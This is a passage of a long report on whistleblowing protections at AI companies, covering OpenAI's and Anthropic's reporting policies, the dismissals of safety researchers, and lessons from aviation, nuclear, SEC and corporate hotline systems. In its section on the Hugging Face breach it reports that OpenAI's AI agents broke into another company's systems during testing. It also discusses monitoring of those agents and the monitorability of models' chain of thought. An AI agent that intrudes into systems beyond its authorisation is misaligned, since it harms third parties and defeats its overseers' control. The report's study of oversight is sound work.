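| Who receives them | Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Compliance, legal, HR, a board member or an outside party, among others | Governance body and two executives (planned) | Managers, legal or HR |
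| Board's role | Hears of concerns that staff escalate | Quarterly updates | Shares oversight of the channel | Not stated | Not stated |
| Deadlines | None for safety reviews | "Promptly" | 7, 30 and 90 days | None stated | None |
| Appeal | None | None stated | Escalation after a missed deadline | None stated | None stated |

### Whether an employee could enforce the promise

A company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. American technology companies usually include a clause that lets them dismiss staff at will. AIWI found no binding language in OpenAI's policy that adds to employees' existing legal protection. OpenAI also makes no promise to waive attorney-client privilege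 over its internal discussions of a report, which could deprive an employee of evidence in a retaliation lawsuit.

Anthropic's policy describes reports about breaches of the scaling policy as legally protected, but AIWI could not establish the legal basis for this. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, so an employee who reports a breach of that framework is probably reporting a violation of law. The scaling policy is voluntary, so someone who reports a breach of it may have only Anthropic's promise to rely on, unless the report also concerns a danger or a false statement that SB 53 covers.

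### Outside evaluations of the policies

AIWI evaluated OpenAI's original three-page policy against the EU Whistleblower Directive and the best-practice principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. It also compared the policy with OpenAI's survey answers. The reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor of business ethics who convened the group that developed the international standard on whistleblowing systems, and Sonya Smallets, an employment lawyer.

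They credited OpenAI with publishing the policy, covering contractors and offering an anonymous hotline that allows two-way communication. They also identified seven weaknesses:

- The legal team had too much control.
- No independent body oversaw the system.
- OpenAI published no measure of how well it worked.
- Reporters had no right to hear what was happening.
- The protections might not be enforceable.
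- Employees could not easily tell which concerns would lead to an independent investigation.
- The policy did not specify who could learn a reporter's name.

In a preliminary assessment of OpenAI's January 2026 policy, AIWI judged that the company had at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI welcomed the central role of Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines, but it found no appeal process, no clear independence from the legal team and executives, and no figures on performance. The policy also omits several things that SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to reporters, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

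AIWI's praise for the deadlines is too generous, because OpenAI lists them only in its procedure for misconduct. If an engineer reports an inadequate safety test, OpenAI does not promise an answer within 30 days.

Since July 2025, AIWI has campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, backed by more than 35 signatories, including Kokotajlo. Two of AIWI's reviewers work for the organisation that hosts it. OpenAI said it was already revising its policy when AIWI shared its findings, so AIWI may not have caused the changes. Another company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name that company to Transformer.

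The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points, using public documents and survey answers. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Google scored higher than OpenAI even though outsiders cannot read Google's policy. Some individual scores are also hard to explain. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way communication, which its policy explicitly offers, and full marks for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, which AIWI could not find. The small differences between the top three are therefore a poor guide to which channel is safer.

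### No published results

None of these companies regularly publishes how many reports it receives, how many it upholds or what happens to the people who make them. The institute gave all nine companies zero for measuring how well their channels work. Anthropic promises to monitor compliance with its policy. AIWI reports that Anthropic once informally shared some information about use of its channel with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but Anthropic has not committed to doing so regularly.

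In August 2024, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI how many reports its hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them and whether the company had disciplined any of the people who made them. The answers would reveal more than any of the scores above. The military's figures are incomplete and easy to misread, but they let auditors and critics find long delays and question why so few complaints succeed. An AI engineer cannot calculate a rate per complaint or per investigation for any of these companies.

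### The case for handling concerns internally

OpenAI argues that safety concerns are often best resolved in the ordinary work of research and preparing launches, because judging them "can be a high context endeavor". A colleague who knows how a test works may settle in an afternoon a question that a regulator would need weeks to understand. Transformer accepts that executives have reason to fear that staff will release trade secrets in the name of whistleblowing, or that constant disputes will make a company unmanageable.

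Many whistleblowers also seem to prefer reporting internally first. AIWI reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had done so, as had the people involved in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. These figures describe different groups, so they can't show how the risk of retaliation for internal reporters compares with the risk for people who went straight to the SEC. Part of the gap is unsurprising, since a manager cannot punish someone for a report he doesn't know about.

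People who report only inside their company also take a legal risk, because the Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law that rewards tips to the SEC, does not protect them from retaliation. AIWI therefore advises AI workers to consult an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally.

Assessing a report takes technical context, which is a good reason to involve the company's own experts, though they may work for the manager whose decision is in question. Secrecy justifies some limits on going to the press, but not on telling the board, which already handles confidential information. Companies can answer faster than a government office that takes more than a year, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has committed to a deadline for answering someone who reports a safety concern.

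## What has happened to AI workers who raised concerns?

AI companies publish no counts of reports or reprisals, so most of the evidence on how they treat people who raise concerns comes from a few disputes that became public. OpenAI is involved in nearly all of them.

### A security memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent the memo to board members. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the human resources department had given him a formal warning for sending it to them.

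OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the story in The Information, reported that the company accused him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking information. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation. Neither outlet could establish what the two men were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner says the leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he sent to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for anything sensitive. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. The company also objected that he had told a think tank and a friend that AGI would probably become a government project. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts Aschenbrenner's claim that such conversations were normal at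 OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues agreed. To thezvi, the list of charges looked like the result of an unsuccessful fishing expedition. That may be right, but the list is Aschenbrenner's, and OpenAI has not published its own.

Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of warning him again. If a court believed that, he would easily meet the contributing-factor test. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they did not lead to his departure.

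Izmailov's case might help decide between them. If he shared similar material but never complained to the board, his dismissal would suggest that OpenAI treated such sharing as a firing offence whether or not the employee had complained. An investigator with access to both files could compare the cases in a day.

### A product launch and a lawsuit

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had told colleagues she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content, partly because she doubted the company could keep teenagers away from it. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination accusation "absolutely false".

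Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI is partly about what counts as a leak, whereas the misconduct alleged against Beiermeister is unrelated to the concern she raised. An investigator would have to find out whether the alleged discrimination took place, when the colleague first complained, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of the same thing. None of that is public. She also raised her objection in ordinary internal discussion, so there may be no dated formal report to compare with the date of the accusation.

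A former xAI engineer instead filed a lawsuit in June 2026 over Grok, the company's chatbot. Its allegations are only one side's account until a court tests them. But a lawsuit can produce evidence that press statements don't, because the worker's lawyers can usually demand internal documents and question managers under oath, unless the judge dismisses the case early or sends it to private arbitration.

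### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Workers who raise concerns can also keep their jobs but fail to change anything. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that slower testing would put the release dates at risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by House Democrats, who cited The New York Times.

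Later evidence supports the two employees. On 29 October OpenAI said it had replayed the incident through its new monitoring system, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than a live one, since the people who built the monitors already knew what the agents had done. Still, the result suggests better monitoring could have given the company time to intervene.

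There is no public sign that OpenAI punished either of them. A count of reprisals would therefore omit their case, even though their warning reached the right people and did not stop the danger. The House Democrats also complained that OpenAI left the warnings out of its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Congress.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

After the breach, OpenAI let outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research and was on contract to METR, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR published the findings at the end of August.

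On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

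OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it repeated that a thorough investigation had found breaches of clear policies, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied reprisal, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but did not say what they were.

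The press reported more specific allegations. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with the expert, Greenblatt, used disappearing messages, which the app deletes after a set time. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

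Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side on 8 October in an open letter to three bodies that advise on or oversee safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they acted within the company's norms at the time. They say OpenAI had never handled an investigation like the one into Hugging Face and was still writing its internal policies during it.

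The table draws on the letter and the researchers' social media posts, which Forlini quotes, as does Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the reasons in the second column. The last column lists records that an investigator would want to see.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer | Records that could settle it |
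|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time | OpenAI's agreement with METR, the policies in force on each date, his messages |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior leaders knew of the work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything | His emails with managers and board members, the material before and after he edited it |
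| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked IT to remove it, and she reported the mistake within minutes | Her requests to IT, the access logs, her message to the executive |

Korbak says he got his reason orally, not in writing. OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. The letter also mentions a rumour among staff about a shared board-level memo. The three say that nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

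Balesni's contacts went well beyond METR. He was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, and newer designs can make that text less informative. Balesni says he coordinated this work with board members and top executives. If so, at least some of OpenAI's leaders knew he was talking to outsiders about a sensitive subject, though they may not have known exactly what he sent.

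The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors within the company, to preserve the monitorability of its models, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. It does not ask for the researchers' jobs back. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end METR's work or restrict its access.

Koch of AIWI accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for allegedly doing so. On 12 September, Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. Later that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the reported dismissals came two days later.

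OpenAI's position is not necessarily contradictory, though the timing is awkward. A company can give an evaluator access under a contract and still forbid employees to send that evaluator other material from their own phones. The question is whether OpenAI had made that distinction clear before October.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent Altman 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply, since only a committee or a full chamber can issue a subpoena. By early December, no court or agency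 was known to have ruled on the dismissals.

### Would OpenAI have dismissed them anyway?

A military investigator would first ask whether the three had made a protected disclosure, which is unclear. Their letter describes cooperation with outsiders and open debate within the company, but no complaint to a hotline or a regulator. METR is a private nonprofit, so a report to it would probably not count under California's statutes. Balesni's conversations with executives might count if he was warning them of a danger or breach the law covers.

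Causation is also harder to establish than in the sergeant's case, where an investigator can separate the report from the alleged poor performance. For Korbak and Balesni, the contact with outside evaluators may be both the act that deserves protection and the act that OpenAI calls misconduct. Asking whether OpenAI would have dismissed them without those contacts does little to separate the two, because by their accounts it would not have.

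A better comparison is with an employee who sent equally sensitive material to an outsider for another reason, such as to get a former colleague's help with an ordinary engineering problem. If OpenAI would have dismissed that person too, its denial that it retaliated is credible. If it normally gives a warning in such cases, the researchers' explanation is more likely. Only OpenAI has the disciplinary records needed to check this.

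Whether the messages to Greenblatt were proper also depends on what they were about. He had worked on OpenAI's premises, so he already had permission to know some of its secrets. But Redwood Research states that the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack. Nearly all the data the investigators analysed came from the week of 7 to 13 July. A message explaining how the agents had coordinated that week could have been proper, but not one about the design of OpenAI's next model.

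Korbak knew about both subjects, having helped METR and worked on why OpenAI's Astra models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. On 1 September, The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra, evidently based on a leak. The three deny being the source and point out that the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. This is a plausible reason to believe them, but one of them could still have spoken carelessly to someone who then talked to a journalist.

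The disappearing messages prove little, because people who handle secrets often use the setting to limit the damage if someone steals a phone. Using it may still have broken a company rule about keeping records. It may also have deleted messages that the researchers could now use to show they had shared nothing confidential.

The timing doesn't show which of the two explanations is right either. The dismissals came a month after both METR's report and the leak about Astra. They also came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to the Free Press Journal. A company that suspects a spy in its offices has a reason to enforce its information rules more strictly. That could explain why OpenAI punished conduct in October that it had tolerated in August, but it would also support the researchers' complaint that the rules changed without notice.

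OpenAI's public explanation also differed from the reasons it gave in private. In employment cases, an employer that keeps changing its explanation can raise suspicion that it is hiding the real reason. Here, though, contact with evaluators, Signal chats and an executive's email could all fall under "handling sensitive information". The private reasons are also known only from the accounts of the people who lost their jobs.

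Wang's account would be the easiest to check. If the IT department's records contain her request to remove the access, and her message to the executive followed within minutes, the email incident looks like a poor reason to dismiss her. OpenAI would then need another reason, perhaps her chats with Greenblatt. If she made no such request, her credibility suffers.

OpenAI may have good reasons to keep its evidence private. Publishing the messages could reveal the secrets it accuses the researchers of mishandling. But keeping the evidence private also means that OpenAI has not had to prove its case to anyone outside the company. If the researchers sued and met California's contributing-factor test, OpenAI could not defend the dismissals just by stating that an internal investigation had found violations.

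### The reporters nobody hears about

The three researchers claim that their dismissal has frightened their former colleagues. Wang wrote that the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The three have an interest in saying so, and they no longer work at OpenAI. But their claim does not depend on who is right about the Signal chats. Employees who cannot tell which contacts OpenAI punished have reason to avoid all of them, including those the company wants them to have.

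In an October 2026 survey, 82% of AI workers said they stay quiet about safety. This figure doesn't show how many stay quiet out of fear, because some may have no concerns or think someone better informed will speak. Workers already worried about safety may also be more willing to answer such a survey.

The public cases are even less representative. They involve people who lost their jobs, were willing to talk about it, and interested a journalist. The public doesn't hear about an engineer who persuades her manager to delay a launch, or about one whose manager quietly moves her to a dull project. The cases are concentrated at OpenAI, perhaps because it treats people who raise concerns worse than its competitors do, because its staff speak more freely, or because journalists follow it more closely.

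Some evidence in the researchers' own letter favours OpenAI. They write that until the week of their dismissal, employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They also write that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone, so the petition is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats someone who raises concerns alone. But it makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed the three simply for holding views that many of their colleagues had publicly endorsed.

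## Which features of reporting channels have worked in other industries?

AI companies publish almost nothing about how their reporting channels perform, but some older channels have long public records. The US aviation and nuclear regulators, the SEC and the companies that sell employee hotlines release figures. Most of these figures count reports or the problems fixed as a result, and far fewer cover what happened to the people who made the reports.

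### A recipient that cannot punish

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

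The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It decided that it would learn more if another body received the reports and didn't tell the FAA who had made them. NASA, which can't suspend a pilot's licence or fine an airline, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

Anyone, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for details. NASA then date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name and returns it without keeping a copy. It deletes anything that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report.

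If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can deal with it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

The FAA adds an incentive to report. Suppose that a pilot accidentally flies below her assigned altitude and the FAA finds out from another source. It can still record a violation. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she can prove that she reported the incident to NASA within 10 days. The stamped slip is her proof. She loses this immunity if:

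- she broke the rule deliberately
- the incident involved a crime or an accident, or showed that she was unqualified or not competent to fly
- the FAA has found another violation by her in the previous five years

Confidentiality has limits too. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, and sends both to the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. The FAA promises not to ask NASA who sent any other report. It says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

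### What two million reports can show

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the programme's first days and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023. The yearly total rose from 90,100 in 2014 to 107,879 in 2019, fell to 65,656 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and recovered to 106,087 in 2023. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports.

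These numbers are good evidence that people use the system, but they are too high as a count of people who choose to write to NASA. Airlines can forward copies of reports from their own internal programmes, so some of the growth may come from automatic transfers. Pilots also file to protect themselves, since a pilot who has made a mistake has an obvious reason to file within 10 days.

It is harder to tell how much safer the system has made flying. NASA credits it with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits crews to essential tasks at critical stages of a flight, but concedes that no one can know how many accidents it has prevented. NASA doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and has no authority to correct hazards itself. The FAA introduced the outside recipient, the confidentiality and the immunity almost together, so we can't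 tell from the volume of reports which matters most.

The immunity protects a pilot from the regulator's penalty for her own mistake, but not from retaliation by her employer, which is what most whistleblowers fear. Her only protection against her employer is anonymity, though that may be enough.

But NASA also deletes the names of other people in a report. If a mechanic reports that a supervisor told staff to skip an inspection, NASA can warn the FAA about the practice but won't name the supervisor. The system therefore works well for fixing hazards but poorly for holding anyone responsible. In February 2026, mechanics sent 260 of the 8,846 reports, while airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695.

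### An internal channel that employees avoided

Boeing set up its own reporting channel, Speak Up, in 2019, after the first crash of a 737 Max. After the two Max crashes killed 346 people, Congress ordered a review by an expert panel of how the company managed safety. The FAA convened the panel in March 2023. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, drew on seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews.

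The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, found that managers who decided on pay, promotions and discipline could also have to investigate safety reports, including those from people who worked under them. Some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation and doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous. People who did submit reports were not consistently told the outcome.

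Most employees preferred to report problems to their managers. This may work well when the manager is competent and has nothing to hide, but the panel could not verify that managers systematically recorded or resolved these concerns. Most military complainants had also gone to their chain of command, so an organisation that tracks only its hotline will miss many concerns.

Some Boeing employees check the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf, which puts them in an awkward position if they reject a colleague's work. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still retaliate, however, because they could influence salaries and the ranking used to decide whom to furlough. Some of these employees said they had been given new assignments they hadn't asked for.

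The panel recommended investigators independent enough to reassure people who report concerns, prompt feedback, a clearer explanation of Speak Up's anonymity, and a written record of concerns raised informally with managers. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps but had "more work to do", according to Fortune (2024). That September, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking their completion, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

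Interviews are a good way to discover distrust, but they can't measure its effects. The panel did not count reprisals or estimate how many hazards went unreported. It asked Boeing for data on whether the company's measures to protect the FAA's delegates had worked, but Boeing supplied none. The panel's recommendations are sensible, but they are expert opinion. No one had compared Boeing sites that used independent investigators with sites that did not.

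### Published counts from nuclear plants

Workers at US nuclear plants can take a safety concern directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. Unlike NASA, the NRC investigates the concerns it receives and can penalise the company. Its website also lists the number of allegations against each plant, including how many came from people on site, how many alleged reprisal and how many were substantiated, and is updated every month (NRC, 2025).

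The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. The agency substantiated 18% of the reactor allegations it closed, the low end of a five-year range of 18 to 26%. For companies that handle nuclear materials, the rate was 39%, down from 56%, though some of those concerns were still open.

The NRC withholds site figures for most of the smaller companies because publishing them could reveal who had complained.

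Complaints of reprisal, which the NRC calls discrimination, were the largest category of concern in 2024. To get an investigation, a worker must present facts on almost the same four questions that military inspectors general ask at screening. Only 41% of the reprisal concerns from reactor sites met this test.

By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the reprisal concerns from 2024. Most of those that merited investigation were still open, so it may yet substantiate some. About a quarter of the complaints that passed the first test had closed, and in 83% of those the worker had withdrawn after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation. The NRC does not explain why these workers withdrew. Some may have reached a private agreement or found another job, while others may have decided that fighting their employer was not worth it.

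The NRC offered mediation in 18 reprisal cases in 2024, and the parties agreed to it in eight. In the past, about half of mediated cases have settled. A settlement may suit the worker, but the NRC then neither investigates the alleged reprisal nor takes enforcement action over it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures suggest that its reporting channel is better at confirming hazards than at confirming retaliation against the people who report them, perhaps because an inspector can examine a valve without judging a manager's motives.

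### Checking whether workers feel free to speak

The NRC looks into a plant's working environment without waiting for someone to prove reprisal. It tries to detect a "chilled" environment, in which several people believe management discourages or suppresses safety concerns. One sign is a sudden increase in allegations from people on site, because workers who trust their employer have less need to call the regulator.

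The NRC decides which plants to examine by comparing each plant's allegation count with the median, which was three in 2024. A plant with 800 to 1,000 people gets a closer review if its count exceeds three times the median. The threshold is 2.25 times the median for smaller plants and 4.5 times for larger ones. Two plants exceeded their thresholds in 2024. Allegations rose from 4 to 20 at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida and from 3 to 11 at Quad Cities in Illinois.

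At Saint Lucie, inspectors first interviewed 12 people from four departments and found that they felt free to raise concerns, although most were reluctant to use the company's own Employee Concerns Program. But most of the allegations were about the operations department, which runs the reactors and was not among those four. After about 75 interviews there, a separate team concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled environment. Most operators would not raise a nuclear safety concern through their chain of command. A plant-wide survey could have hidden this by averaging the operators' answers with everyone else's.

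Staff running the company's internal programme had also missed a warning sign. They had noticed more concerns from the operations department but no complaints of reprisal. The NRC had received six reprisal complaints from the plant's employees that year. It closed all six as unsubstantiated, and a third of the complainants chose not to pursue the matter. The NRC could therefore establish that operators were afraid to speak up without finding that managers had illegally retaliated in any of these six cases.

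Both high and low allegation counts are ambiguous. Quad Cities had a high count, but inspectors spoke with 179 people there and judged the environment adequate. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) shows that allegations about Saint Lucie from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025. The NRC's intervention may have worked, and its inspectors found no new problems in March 2025. But the number had been unusually high and would probably have fallen anyway, and some workers may have given up reporting. Only interviews can separate these explanations, and the March inspection included just 29 people.

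The NRC may soon spend less time on this oversight. In 2026, its staff proposed changes that, together with others already approved, would cut yearly inspection time from 2,018 hours to 1,245, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. The cuts would affect inspections of how plants identify and resolve problems, the type of inspection that included the interviews at Saint Lucie and Quad Cities.

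### What heavy use of a hotline predicts

Companies that received more internal whistleblowing reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts involved were smaller, according to the largest study of the relationship. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies, using records from NAVEX, a company that sells hotline systems. Managers nonetheless often take a rise in hotline reports as a sign that something is wrong.

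The two professors' post *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives effect sizes for an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. It compares companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread around an average. The more active company had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

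Companies that received more reports had fewer lawsuits. One proposed explanation is that reports let managers fix problems before they end up in court. This is plausible, because if the companies had received more reports simply because they had more wrongdoing, they should also have had more lawsuits.

A harder objection to answer is that good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, such as treating customers honestly. If so, a badly run company that installed the same hotline would gain little. Companies that used their hotlines heavily were also more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance used them less. Stubben and Welch present their results as associations, and because the companies chose how much to promote their hotlines, the study cannot show whether hotline use itself reduced lawsuits.

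The study also measures benefits to the company, so a case in which an employee reports a fraud, the company stops it and she then loses her job would count as a success if she never sued. The results should reassure directors who worry that a busy hotline makes them look bad, but they do not show that using one is safe for employees.

Directors can now compare their company's reporting rate with that of others. Among NAVEX's customers in 2025, the median was 1.65 reports per 100 employees, nearly 5% above the record of the previous two years, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026). At that rate, a company with 2,000 employees would receive 33 reports a year. If it received two, its directors should ask whether employees know about the hotline and trust it. The sample covers 2.37 million reports from 4,052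 organisations, but it includes only organisations that bought NAVEX's product.

### Anonymous, second-hand and sparse reports

Hotline vendors' data differ on how many people report anonymously. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) reports that 71.5% of reporters in the data behind the lawsuit study identified themselves. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, reports that 56% of its cases are anonymous and that the share has grown since 2019. The vendors have different customers and the figures come from different years, so the gap between them is little evidence of a trend. Neither figure shows whether anonymous reporters suffer less reprisal.

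Welch and Stubben found that second-hand reports were, on average, more useful than first-hand ones in preventing lawsuits and fines. They think this is because the two kinds of report tend to cover different problems. Someone writing about their own experience may complain about a broken thermostat, while someone passing on what they have heard is more likely to suspect a colleague of embezzlement. They recommend treating hearsay as a reason to look for direct evidence, and do not suggest punishing anyone based on it.

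Until August 2019, the US intelligence community's form for reporting urgent concerns listed "reliable, first-hand information" as necessary for the inspector general to find a concern credible, though the statute did not require it. An employee who believed this might have withheld a secondhand report, the kind that Welch and Stubben found most valuable.

Reports with little detail were also especially useful. Compliance officers told the professors that some people write only a few lines to see who responds before they trust anyone with the rest. This adds to the doubts about strict early screens such as Hegseth's seven-day credibility check. The evidence is weaker than for the link between report volume and lawsuits, because the compliance officers were recalling cases and did not compare the results of different screening rules.

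Companies substantiate reports of retaliation much less often than other reports. In 2024 they substantiated only 18% of retaliation reports worldwide, according to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*, which draws on NAVEX's data. For reports of all kinds, public companies' rates were 42% in North America and 43 to 47% in other regions (NAVEX, 2025), though the samples differ slightly.

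The 18% rate is higher than the rates for military and intelligence complaints, but this does not show that companies treat whistleblowers better. Each company judges complaints against its own managers, and nobody outside the company checks the decisions. Companies may also use different standards of proof and rules about which reports to count.

### Paying people to go outside

The SEC offers whistleblowers money as well as legal protection. It pays people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful enforcement case with penalties above $1 million. Awards are 10 to 30% of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A whistleblower whose information led to a $10 million penalty could receive $1 million to $3 million, which might make up for a lost career.

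Most people who send tips to the SEC receive no award. The agency received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and denied awards to 275 people, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. It paid a little over $60 million to 48 people that year, down from $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*. Two people shared about $98 million of the 2024 total, so yearly sums depend heavily on a few large cases.

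These figures show that the programme attracts tips and that some lead to penalties, but not how many violations would have gone undetected without awards, because some whistleblowers would have come forward anyway. The programme also pays nothing to someone who reports a serious danger that breaks no securities law, or a violation that the SEC stops before it becomes expensive.

Companies have long objected that awards encourage employees to bypass internal channels, and countries considering award programmes have debated the same question (Iwasaki 2025). The usual reply is that most successful whistleblowers report to their employer first. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, 75% did so in 2021. This suggests that awards have not led most successful whistleblowers to skip internal channels. But the figure excludes people whose tips failed, and without a comparable figure from before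 awards, it doesn't show whether awards reduced internal reporting.

Stubben and Welch found no evidence that greater use of a company's internal reporting system was associated with more reports to regulators. They also did not report an association with fewer, so a good internal channel may not keep problems from reaching regulators, though some companies hope it will.

Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman (2015) reported in a letter to the Ontario Securities Commission that companies that had lobbied against the SEC programme had weaker internal channels than companies that had not. The lobbying companies' channels were more likely to lead directly to management and less likely to offer an independent recipient, such as the board's audit committee or an outside hotline.

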